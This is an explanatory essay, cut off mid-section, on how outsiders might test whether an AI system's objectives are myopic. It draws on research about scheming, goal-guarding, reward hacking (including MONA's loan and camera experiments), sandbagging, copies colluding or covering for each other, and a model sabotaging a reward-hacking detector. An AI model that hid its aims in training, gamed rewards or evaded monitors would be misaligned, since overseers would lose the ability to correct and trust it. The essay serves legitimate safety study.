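# Checking from outside whether a deployed AI system's objectives are local or myopic

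## What it means to say that an AI system's objectives are local or myopic

In AI safety research, a local objective covers only a stated part of what a system can affect, such as one task, one output or one set of variables. A myopic objective is a local objective limited in time, so it gives no weight to effects after a stated point. Either kind of limit is called the objective's boundary. For example, a translation system with a myopic objective tries to translate the current document well. It would not make that translation slightly worse to get easier documents next week, even if it knew how.

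Several proposals for safe AI rely on building systems with local or myopic objectives. If a system's objective doesn't depend on what happens next week, it doesn't depend on whether operators shut the system down or retrain it then. But a trained neural network's objective is somewhere in its parameters, and nobody can simply read it off. The builder at least knows how the training went, while a hospital that buys the system or a regulator who has to approve it often has little more than the builder's word and a chance to try the system out. To work out what other evidence they could get, we first need to know exactly what the builder is claiming.

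### Objectives, rewards and capabilities

An objective is whatever criterion a system uses to choose among the actions or plans open to it. In reinforcement learning, a large part of how developers now train AI systems, the system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and an update to the network makes well-scored actions more likely. This score, called the reward, shapes the objective but can differ from it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a case in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training only in order to gain power later, draws the general lesson that the structure of a training process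 does not determine which objectives it produces. Even the hypothesis that a system's objective is to get reward therefore needs its own evidence.

A system's objective can be myopic even when the system is capable of longer-range work. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post by Arun for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a fictional forecasting model called Requiem. Its one-week forecasts are excellent and its one-month forecasts beat the best human forecasters. When asked in August about a November election, it gives polished reasoning that turns out to be wrong. In the story, this happens because training always scored answers soon after the model gave them. Training could reward forecasts for accuracy if they came due within about a month, but it could reward longer ones only for looking good. Requiem was largely capable of making a good three-month forecast, but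 its objective gave it no reason to do so.

The reverse case matters more for safety. A system may model the year 2040 in detail without choosing any of its actions to affect what happens then. Good long-range forecasts therefore do not refute a claim that a system is myopic, nor do bad ones support it.

In a separate essay on when AI systems have reason to seek power, Carlsmith distinguishes a system's ability to plan from its motivations, the criteria it uses to choose among plans. Worrying power-seeking requires motivations that concern outcomes, over a period long enough for the system to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computing power useful but not have time to hack its way to it. Carlsmith also points out that motivations have parts. Training might unintentionally give a system a notion of harmlessness that includes harm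 in the distant future. It would then be false to claim that the system's objectives are myopic, even if it were short-sighted about its coding.

### Where the boundary can lie

The most common way to state a boundary is to say that a system "only cares about the current episode", but Carlsmith distinguishes two things people mean by an episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that the developer has decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the stretch of actions whose results training actually uses to reinforce a given action. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode cannot exceed six months, because no update to the network depended on anything later, and it may well be far shorter.

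The intuitive and the incentivised episode often coincide, but they don't have to. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so one might call each token an episode. But training also adjusts the network's computation at earlier tokens to reduce errors on later ones, so the network learns to prepare ahead. As another example, a developer might have a thousand agents play a hundred games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. Each game looks like an episode, but the selection favours an agent that sacrifices early games to do better in the last one.

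Sometimes the cause is harder to see. In experiments by David Krueger and colleagues, cited by Carlsmith, simple agents chose each day between taking a small reward now and leaving a larger one for the next day's agent. Agents trained with policy gradients, the simplest method, took the small reward. Some agents trained with Q-learning, another standard method, learned to leave the larger one almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored reward from later days.

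Alex Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An episode therefore need not match one transcript. Suppose a model writes some code and later in the same transcript has to confess any cheating. If the confession earns its own reward, the coding and the confession are separate episodes, and a system that cares only about the current episode has no reason to protect the coding reward by hiding the cheating. If instead forty transcripts feed into one software project and all receive a single score at the end, they form one episode, which could last weeks. If a system treats its whole deployment as one episode, caring only about the current episode rules out very little, and seizing control of the reward becomes a more plausible way to score well.

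Developers can also lengthen an episode by accident. Carlsmith warns against editing rewards after they have been recorded, since a system trained that way could come to care that nobody ever changes its recorded reward, no matter how far in the future.

Mallen's main subject is a family of systems he calls fitness-seekers, which aim at doing well by the process that selects them. The familiar member is the reward-on-the-episode seeker, which wants a high reward for the current episode and nothing else. A return-on-the-action seeker is narrower. In basic reinforcement learning, training reinforces the action at time *t* in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

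G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at time *t*, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. At γ = 0, only the present reward counts. A return-on-the-action seeker tries to make G_t high for its current action, regardless of the returns on other actions in the episode. When the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, so the two kinds of system behave identically. They behave differently when training scores different actions by different standards. Mallen thinks return-on-the-action seekers might be safer, because a single action gives a system little opportunity to stage a takeover.

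The third member of the family, the deployment influence seeker, has a wider boundary. It aims to be the system doing the work after release, and it will give up reward to get there. Its concern usually extends only to the end of deployment, so it is still short-sighted compared with a system plotting for decades ahead. But unlike a pure reward-seeker, it has a motive to look harmless. This makes it harder to detect with honest tests, which give the system accurate information and reward it for acting on its real goals.

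A boundary in calendar time ("nothing after this week") differs from a boundary at the end of the episode. An episode can run for months, and a thousand other episodes can run during the same afternoon. A system whose objective covers everything until Friday might therefore help another copy of itself in a different episode on Wednesday.

Providers run many copies, or instances, of one model at once, so a reward-seeker may want reward for one copy or for many. An on-episode reward-seeker wants reward only on its current episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for some larger self, such as every copy with the same weights. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a May 2026 follow-up from Redwood Research, Mallen expects an on-episode system to inform on another instance readily if doing so earns it reward, while a beyond-episode system might cover for that instance.

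Finally, the boundary may be between different effects of a system's output, rather than between times or copies. *Partial Agency*, a 2019 essay by Abram Demski, starts with prediction. A weather model should change its forecast to fit the weather, but should not aim to change the weather to fit its forecast. Demski describes this as optimising through one channel, the quality of the answer, while ignoring another, the answer's influence on what there is to predict. Leaving an off switch alone is similar, because the system does not try to influence the switch even though the switch affects how well it does.

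Replying to the essay, Wei Dai showed that a limit in time does not guarantee a limit of this sort. A predictor's only objective might be its score on the present question, and once capable enough, it might print a string that exploits a bug in the computer and overwrites the stored correct answer. That system would be completely myopic but would still use a channel it was supposed to leave alone. Demski agreed, and concluded that myopia may be the weaker condition.

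### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Developers can control a system's training more easily than they can control what the training produces. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. Myopic training reinforces each action based only on results inside the boundary. A finished system has myopic cognition if its reasoning gives no weight to anything outside the boundary. Xu and Hubinger hold that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and they admit that nobody yet has a precise account of myopic cognition.

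A model trained over a short period can still learn a long-term objective. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could learn to maximise gold coins over those ten minutes, or to maximise them over all time, which may earn just as much reward in training. Evolution offers a real example, or at least an analogy. It has been running for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected people for their effects a trillion years from now, yet some people care about those effects.

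To reason about the difference, Xu and Hubinger use a button. An agent that presses it gets +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next, while an agent that refrains gets nothing either way. Assume that the agent wants reward. Let *w* be the weight on later payoffs, that is, how much one unit of reward in the next episode counts in its choice compared with one unit now. Pressing is then worth

1 − 10*w*

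and refraining is worth 0. The agent presses if 1 − 10*w* is greater than 0, which means if *w* is below 0.1. At *w* = 0 pressing is worth the full +1. At *w* = 0.5 it is worth −4, and the agent holds back. If each episode counts as one step of discounting, *w* is simply γ.

Xu and Hubinger use the agent that refrains from pressing the button as a stand-in for a deceptive one, since both give up something now to get more later. They want agents that reliably press it.

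But an agent with *w* = 0.05 also presses, and the difference between 0.05 and zero can matter a great deal. Suppose an action loses the agent nothing inside the boundary and brings a benefit *b* outside it. Its value to the agent is *wb*, which is positive for any *w* above zero. Mallen similarly argues that a fitness-seeker with a slight interest in long-term power would probably still take a large reward offered now, but might also quietly undermine future safety work whenever doing so required little sacrifice.

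### Why anyone wants such a system, and why myopia is not enough

The argument for myopia is that much of what people fear from advanced AI requires a system to care about later outcomes. A system that hides its real aims during training to act on them after release gives up something now for a later gain. If it places no weight on that gain, it has no reason to hide them. The same reasoning applies to resisting shutdown or correction, as long as their effects fall outside the boundary.

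Carlsmith considers a case in which no AI takeover could succeed in under six months. A reward-on-the-episode seeker whose episode is shorter than that would have no reason to help with a takeover, and it would have a reason to expose another system's plot if doing so earned it reward. It would also have no motive to sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability) on a task whose result humans can check within the episode, whereas a far-sighted system might hide a skill now to use it later.

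One drawback of myopic objectives is that they make an AI system less useful for long-term tasks. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want from AI fit within fairly short horizons, but "help this company grow over the next five years" does not, and neither does managing a pension.

Xu and Hubinger would like the idea to work, but they spend most of their essay on how it fails. They argue that myopia does not determine which goal a system pursues. An agent could pursue the goal "do not press the button" one moment at a time, and it would act just like the patient agent despite having no regard for the future. Because some myopic objective fits any sequence of actions, knowing that a system is myopic is never enough to call it safe. An agent would be dangerous if its goal at each moment were to do well by the training algorithm. Xu and Hubinger think this unlikely in practice, because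 that goal is more complicated than most things developers train for and they see no way that training would produce it.

Uncertainty about its own situation can also make a myopic agent act as if it were patient. Suppose pressing the button instead makes every agent acting after step 1,000 lose 10, and the agent does not know which step it is at. If it gives probability *p* to being past step 1,000, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10*p*, so it refrains once *p* exceeds 0.1. The algebra matches the original button, but this agent has no concern for the future. It refrains because it might itself be one of the agents that lose 10. A system unsure whether it is in training or in use could behave deceptively for the same reason.

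Reasoning about copies leads to a similar result. An agent may conclude that its predecessor will decide as it does because the two are nearly identical. If both refrain, the agent gives up a reward of 1 but avoids a penalty of 10, so it gains 9 within its own episode. Whether a system reasons this way depends on its decision theory, which is the rule it uses to connect choices with outcomes. A builder who reports only a discount factor has not described the system's decision theory.

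A system can still cause harm when its objectives are local or myopic. If it wants its overseer's approval right now, it has a reason to tamper with the overseer's brain right now, if it can. Mallen worries more about AI safety research. Fitness-seekers try hard only where someone might check, and this research is difficult to check, so they could produce a great deal of it that looks excellent but is no good. Many fitness-seekers also want so little that another party could win them over with a small bribe.

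Despite these objections, a reliable limit on the system's horizon would rule out a large class of long-term plots. But Carlsmith adds that the more comfort people take from a limited horizon, the more they need to make sure that the limit holds.

### A claim that someone could check

"Our system is myopic" is too loose to test. A version that could turn out false, and that an outsider could in principle show to be false, has this form: *this system, in these deployment conditions, does not choose actions for their effects beyond this boundary.*

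The system may be a bare model or a model inside a scaffold, which is the software that supplies prompts, memory, tools and calls to other models. A model that retains nothing between calls can still be part of an agent that keeps notes for months, and the customer buys the whole agent. The deployment conditions include whether training continues after release, whether copies can leave messages for one another, and what the tools can access.

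A person outside the company has to be able to recognise the boundary of a local objective. "The current episode" is hard for an outsider to recognise once the system is in use. Mallen concedes that it is unclear what a reward-seeker does then, when there may be no reward to seek; quite plausibly it carries on as though it were still in training. A boundary such as "when the customer closes the support ticket" describes the training less accurately but is much easier for an outsider to check.

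The words "for their effects" also matter. Code written this afternoon may run for ten years, and calling the system that wrote it myopic means only that those ten years played no part in its choice of what to write. For a coding assistant, the claim might be that this version, run without memory between tasks and without further training, does not choose its edits for the sake of anything that happens after the task's tests have run. Statements such as "we trained it on short tasks" and "it forgets each conversation" are not claims of this kind, because the first describes the training and the second describes a capability.

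Customers, regulators and outside evaluators might all have to check. A customer who uses the system over the internet usually sees its inputs, its outputs and the provider's published documents. A customer who downloads an open-weight model can examine the network itself, but rarely the training data or the scoring rules used to train it. A regulator sees what the law entitles it to demand, usually documents such as test results, risk assessments and incident reports. An outside evaluator works under an agreement with the builder, who normally sets the terms, and may get more, such as a version with the safeguards off, the model's written reasoning, or a few weeks' access to its internal activity.

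An outsider seldom sees how the builder assigned reward during training. Carlsmith would examine this first to find out how long the incentivised episode was, and he would also want experiments.

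## Why the same behaviour fits both short-sighted and far-sighted objectives

An outsider checking a claim of myopia cannot tell how far ahead the system's objective reaches from its choices alone, even with a complete record of them in every situation it meets. For any agent that plans for the long run, there is another agent with no interest in the future that makes the same choices. Economists ran into this problem decades ago when studying people and firms, and they found a partial solution.

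### A short-sighted match for any far-sighted agent

The argument uses a standard quantity from reinforcement learning. Let Q*(s, a) be the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as possible ever after:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ V*(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the action itself, s′ is the situation it leads to, and V*(s′) is the most reward the agent can expect from there on. When chance decides the next situation, the second term is an average. A far-sighted agent picks the action with the highest Q*.

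A second agent has γ = 0, so it counts only present reward, and its present reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* equals Q*(s, a). It picks the action with the highest present reward, which is the action with the highest Q*, so the two agents make the same choice in every situation. Researchers often model an imperfect agent as picking each action with a probability that rises with its Q-value. Under that model, the agents' mistakes don't distinguish them either, because their Q-values are identical.

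The button from the previous section gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. With γ = 0.9, and counting each episode as one step, pressing is worth 1 − 9 = −8 and refraining is worth 0, so a patient agent refrains. Another agent might have γ = 0 and a present reward of −8 for pressing and 0 for refraining. It also refrains, but only because of the reward in the current episode.

Somebody had to look ahead to arrive at −8, but it need not have been the agent. A child may brush her teeth every night for her father's praise, which he gives because he is thinking about her teeth at forty.

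Changing the consequences can distinguish the patient agent from some short-sighted agents, but not all. Suppose the penalty in the next episode falls from 10 to 1. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to the patient agent, so it presses, while the agent with a fixed dislike of the button still refrains. But if a notice beside the button displays the penalty, a short-sighted agent's present reward for pressing might be −8 when the notice shows 10 and 0.1 when it shows 1. That agent would behave like the patient one in both cases. Present reward could depend in this way on anything the agent can perceive, so a tester cannot tell the two kinds of agent apart from behaviour without assuming something about what present reward can depend on.

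### MONA, where the overseer supplies the foresight

Some AI developers have deliberately put themselves in the father's position. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method targets reward hacking, in which a system scores well by doing something its designers would not want if they understood it. It deals with hacks that take several steps, where an early step sets up a later one and neither would earn the high score alone.

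Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the early step credit for reward that arrives later, so it reinforces the set-up along with the hack. MONA removes that credit. It reinforces each step only according to

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or even a whole research project. What the overseer must not do is wait to see how the agent's action turns out and score that.

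The formula has the same form as Q*, with approval in place of γV*. If the overseer's estimates were perfect, the sum would equal Q*, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that with such ideal approval a MONA agent behaves optimally in the original long-run problem. On his podcast AXRP (episode 43, 2025), Daniel Filan drew the same conclusion while interviewing David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper: if approval is the Q-function, MONA is just normal reinforcement learning. Real overseers are less perceptive, and the method's safety depends on their limits, because the agent should learn only long-range plans whose purpose the overseer can see.

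Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were correct and valid, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the agents trained in the ordinary way typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent's function sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less reward in training, but their code did better on tests the agents had not written.

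In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agents averaged about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored more, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. They had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply and the MONA agents' hardly changed.

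The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent earns reward for pushing boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent is meant to deliver one box, but it can block the camera with a box and then push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the released data. Ordinary training produced this hack 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

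Those MONA agents had a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with trained classifiers, the best version still showed no hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short (1,536 steps for that version, compared with about a million in the original), so the agent probably hadn't learned the task yet.

"Myopic" here describes the training. The test-writing step got no credit for what happened in the coding step, yet the finished agent wrote varied tests, which are useful mainly for the code that comes next. Those tests are consistent with an agent that cared about the later code, as an outsider could reasonably conclude, and with one that cared only about approval for the tests.

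A variant of the loan experiment shows especially clearly that strictly myopic training can produce behaviour that is useful only in the next step. Instead of asking an overseer for approval, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model read the summary and decide the loan, and used the score of that decision as the approval. The agent still received only a one-step reward, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would decide by nationality.

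MONA also does not guarantee a myopic objective in the finished system. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. A model might still carry out long hacks because of a character its developers had given it by other means. In the interview, Filan raised an older objection from the researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer who imagines the future badly may approve the first step of a bad plan. Lindner agreed that a policy could be optimal under myopic training and still carry out such a plan, but claimed that training is much less likely to find such a policy. That seems a fair defence of the method, but it concerns probabilities during training, which an outsider cannot check from the finished system's behaviour.

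Lindner also said that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings is already roughly MONA, because it typically optimises one response at a time. Many companies could therefore truthfully say they had trained a chatbot myopically without having shown much about its objective.

A system's long-run results don't reliably show how far ahead it looks. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible total, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The one-step agent succeeds by luck, because the option that looks best immediately also happens to be best in the end.

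### How economists try to measure patience

Economists would like to know, for example, whether someone stays in education for later wages or because they enjoy it. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, studied models in which a person picks one of a few options in each period and the choice affects what comes next. They assume that the economist already knows how random tastes vary and how much one reference option is worth. Every discount factor then fits the observed choices equally well, each with its own unique set of present payoffs for the other options. They also cite a 1993 proof by Charles Manski that any such model of forward-looking people fits the data exactly as well as one with a discount factor of 0, which is the Q* argument again.

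Many economists assume a plausible value for the discount factor, such as 0.95. The better option is to find an exclusion restriction, meaning a variable that changes later payoffs but not present ones. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives an example from American drug insurance. In its data, patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A given prescription costs the patient the same at a running total of $1,000 as at $2,400, and presumably does as much good, but filling it at $2,400 may soon leave the patient paying full price. A myopic patient doesn't cut back until the price rises, while a forward-looking patient near the threshold late in the year starts cutting back before then.

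In the simplest case, the discount factor follows from one equation:

change in the log-odds of choosing an option = γ × change in its expected later payoff

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing the option and the chance of choosing the reference option. In a numerical example from Abbring and Daljord, the log-odds change by 0.040. If the later payoff changed by a fixed 0.129, γ would be 0.040 / 0.129, or about 0.31.

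Usually, though, the later payoff also depends on γ, because a patient person will still be looking ahead when they make next year's decision. Once Abbring and Daljord allow for this, the same data fit both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95. Someone who cares a little about a large later difference can respond just as much as someone who cares a lot about a small one. An exclusion restriction therefore narrows the possible discount factors to a finite list (leaving aside values very close to 1), but not always to a single number. It does give a single number in some problems, such as when to replace a bus engine, because replacement resets the mileage to zero and removes the effect of earlier choices.

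A lack of response is consistent with myopia (γ = 0), but it is little evidence for it if nothing was at stake later. For example, firms that can enter and leave a market for free can decide based on this period's profits alone, so their entries and exits don't show how patient they are. Even when something is at stake, later gains and losses can cancel out, so the tester has to check whether some positive γ also predicts no response. Myopia is the sole remaining explanation only if no positive γ does.

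A single discount factor may also be the wrong description. A system whose objective ends with its task could be very patient within the task and indifferent to everything after it. Economists have a similar model called present bias, with one discount for each period of delay and an extra one for anything that isn't immediate. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two exclusion restrictions to identify both discounts.

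Such discounting can also make an agent look more short-sighted than it is. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an agent that divides a reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. The agent can join a gym for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then receive a benefit of 30. At the start the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. Someone who saw only the second decision might conclude that the agent ignored the future, even though it gave the later benefit half its full weight.

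Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has the same difficulties. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that one can recover an agent's reward, up to a constant, by observing the agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, provided the reward stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) finds that when several experts share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors, simple methods allow degenerate answers in which several experts get the same discount factor.

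All these methods need something to stay fixed, and with an AI system it may not. Suppose an agent has been trained with MONA to value its overseer's approval, and a tester raises the button's penalty in the next episode from 1 to 10. A sensible overseer now disapproves of pressing, so the agent's present reward for pressing falls and the agent doesn't press the button. A tester who assumed the present reward was unchanged would wrongly conclude that the agent cared about the next episode.

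Abbring and Daljord point out that data can sometimes refute a false exclusion restriction. But if some set of payoffs satisfies the restriction, the data cannot refute it, and the economist has to defend it on other grounds. For an AI system, the obvious grounds would be the builder's records of how it scored the system's actions in training, if outsiders could see them.

### Short-sighted agents that act for the future anyway

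A present reward equal to Q* is a rather contrived objective. But an agent that wants ordinary reward, only for itself and only in the present episode, can also refrain from pressing the button. As mentioned in the previous section, this can happen if the agent thinks that similar agents will decide as it does, or if it doesn't know which step it is at.

The first kind of reasoning is called superrationality. A superrational agent assumes that others who reason in the same way will reach the same decision, so it chooses as if for all of them. If it pressed the button, it would have to conclude that its predecessor had pressed too. It leaves the button alone for that reason, not for its successor's benefit.

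*Open Problems with Myopia* applies this to deception, where the agent's existence might be at stake. A model that showed its real aims in training might undergo a large update that removed them. If each version hides its aims, assuming earlier versions did the same, the aims can survive even though no version cares about later versions.

Xu and Hubinger use a prisoner's dilemma between two selfish agents, Alice and Bob, to show how uncertainty about one's own position can change behaviour. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one defects alone, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −1. Defecting is never worse than cooperating and is sometimes better. This changes if there is a 50% chance that the rewards arrive as if Alice and Bob had swapped actions. When only one of them defects, each can then expect (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If Bob cooperates, Alice now gets 1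 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0.5 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. Though still selfish, she should therefore cooperate whatever Bob does, because if she defects, she might receive the reward meant for the other agent.

They also describe an agent with two buttons. STOP gives it +1 and ends the environment, while DEFERENCE gives it -1 and gives the previous episode's agent +10. An agent that is sure it exists would press STOP. But if the agent suspects it is a simulation that the earlier agent is running to decide whether to let it exist, it has a selfish reason to press DEFERENCE.

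The table below compares four agents that all refrain from pressing the original button. The fourth faces the variant in which agents after step 1,000 receive the penalty, and it assigns a 20% probability to being one of those later agents.

| Why the agent refrains | Weight on later episodes | Value of pressing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants reward in later episodes too | 0.9 | 1 − 9 = −8 | 0 |
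| Its present reward equals Q* | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| It expects its predecessor to choose as it does | 0 | 1 − 10 = −9 | 0 |
| It may itself be one of the agents that pay | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

Only the first agent's objective includes later episodes. Different changes in circumstances would lead each agent to press, but a tester has to think of an explanation before designing a test for it.

One reply is that developers can build agents that ignore this reasoning. Xu and Hubinger half-jokingly propose a "dumb decision theory". An agent that used it would always defect against copies of itself, break any deal with agents at other times, never doubt where it was, and never turn itself into another kind of agent. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, already produces much of this behaviour. The predecessor's choice is in the past, so pressing causes a gain of 1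 and no loss to the agent itself. But an agent that follows causal decision theory may see that agents that accept such deals do better, and rewrite itself to do the same.

Training might also have this effect without anyone designing a decision theory. A commenter on the essay argues that policy-gradient training teaches reward-seeking agents to defect against their copies, provided that training includes such situations. Selection among whole agents, such as keeping the best of a large population, could instead favour agents that collude. The commenter is less hopeful about an agent's uncertainty over its position, on which training may exert little or no pressure. Another commenter adds that it isn't enough for an agent to be sure where it is, since it could be sure that it is in a simulation.

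I would not dismiss the reply about training, since developers have some control here. But whether the reply holds for a given system depends on the selection method and the situations that came up in training, and neither is visible in the system's ordinary behaviour.

### Reward for one episode or for all of them

The same problem arises in telling an on-episode reward-seeker from a beyond-episode one, whose objective also includes reward for its other copies. If training episodes don't affect one another, the total reward is R₁ + R₂ + R₃ and so on, where each term depends only on what happens in its own episode. A system therefore maximises the total by maximising each term separately. Both systems then behave the same way and earn the same scores, so training doesn't favour either.

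On-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers behave differently when one episode can affect reward in another. When a confession of cheating earns its own reward, as in the coding example in the previous section, an on-episode reward-seeker confesses. A beyond-episode reward-seeker may give up that reward and keep quiet, because a confession could lead the developers to block the cheat. When several copies work on one codebase and each earns reward for its own part, a beyond-episode reward-seeker may neglect its part to help the others. It might also spend effort tampering with a grader that will score later episodes, even though this earns it nothing in the current one.

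Training that includes such cases penalises concern for other episodes. This may turn the system into an on-episode reward-seeker, or it may teach the system goal-guarding, which means behaving well in training so that training does not change its goals. A successful goal-guarder confesses when it should and does its own share of the work, so its scores again match those of an on-episode reward-seeker.

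There are several reasons to expect the narrower objective. Reasoning about other episodes brings no reward in the current one, and a goal-guarder can make mistakes that lose it reward, such as wrongly deciding that training is over. The two objectives are also so similar that a small change to the network might turn the wider one into the narrower one. Finally, a system that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would know that it couldn't do so during training, so it could wait, whereas a beyond-episode reward-seeker keeps getting easy chances to help its other copies, and training can correct it each time it takes one.

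On the other side, training text tends to refer to an AI system by a single name, and developers train it to have a consistent character. If such a model starts to seek reward for "itself", that may well include every copy. A reward-seeker also has to understand how training scores it, which is much of what goal-guarding requires. Developers release models that pass their tests, which gives a beyond-episode reward-seeker a reason to pass, whereas an on-episode one gains nothing from being released. The on-episode model's objective may also drift after release, which is a separate problem.

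There is little direct evidence either way. In one experiment, a model had to write instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking. It quietly made them faulty, although the classifier would never run on that episode. This looks like concern for other episodes, but researchers had trained the model to hack rewards. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single instance.

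Researchers who weighed these considerations in 2026 gave tentative credences, based on personal judgement, for reward-seekers in the near future: 55% for on-episode reward-seekers, 25% for beyond-episode ones that guard their goals, and 20% for beyond-episode ones that don't. They favoured the on-episode kind mainly because they doubted near-future models would be good at goal-guarding, thought a model's idea of itself was easy to change, and expected some interaction between training episodes.

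Even if those numbers are right, observing behaviour can refine them only to a limited extent. Suppose a test catches every beyond-episode reward-seeker that doesn't guard its goals, but on-episode reward-seekers and goal-guarders always pass. If a reward-seeking system passes, the probability that it is on-episode rises from 55% to 55/(55 + 25), or about 69%. Repeating the test would leave the probability at 69%, because goal-guarders would pass every time.

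## Testing whether a system gives up present gain for later gain

To test a claim of myopia directly, a tester can offer the system a choice between an option with a larger gain inside the boundary and one with a smaller gain inside it but a larger gain beyond it. The tester then changes only the later gain and checks whether the choice changes. This design creates the kind of exclusion restriction that economists have to search for.

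A coding assistant whose objective is a high score could spend all its time on the current task, or give up 2 points there to write notes that will earn the next copy of the assistant *L* points on a different task. If *w* is the weight it gives to later payoffs, the net value of writing the notes is *wL* − 2, so it writes them when *wL* is greater than 2. If it doesn't write them when *L* is 10 but does when *L* is 100, then *w* lies between 0.02 and 0.2. An assistant whose objective stops at the end of the task passes the test because it won't write the notes, however large *L* is.

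Comparing the assistant's choices at different values of *L* shows much more than a single choice would. The assistant might write notes even when *L* is 0, because the programmers whose work it learned from usually did.

If the choice doesn't change, the assistant may have misread the offer. The tester can check this by moving the later payoff inside the boundary, so that the notes help with the second half of the same task. If the assistant ignores a good trade there too, the test gives no evidence about where its objective stops.

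The tester also needs to try the test on models already known to be far-sighted or short-sighted, to check that the far-sighted ones fail and the short-sighted ones pass. Otherwise the test may be missing far-sightedness or picking up something else. Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a known trait, and they call the result a model organism. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured how twelve language models trade risk against return. Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the targets closely. There is no obvious obstacle to doing the same for patience, although a model that makes short-sighted choices on its training examples may still not have a short-sighted objective.

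### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Tests of this kind began with *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The paper's main concern is a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. Such a system can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience to be easier to predict. Designers usually want only the better predictions. A common precaution is to train the system on immediate results, so that it is never rewarded for changing the audience. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments to test when that precaution works.

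In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so its best prediction for the current step is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step's first number fully predictable. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this sacrifice.

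The second environment is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's opponent is itself one step earlier. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

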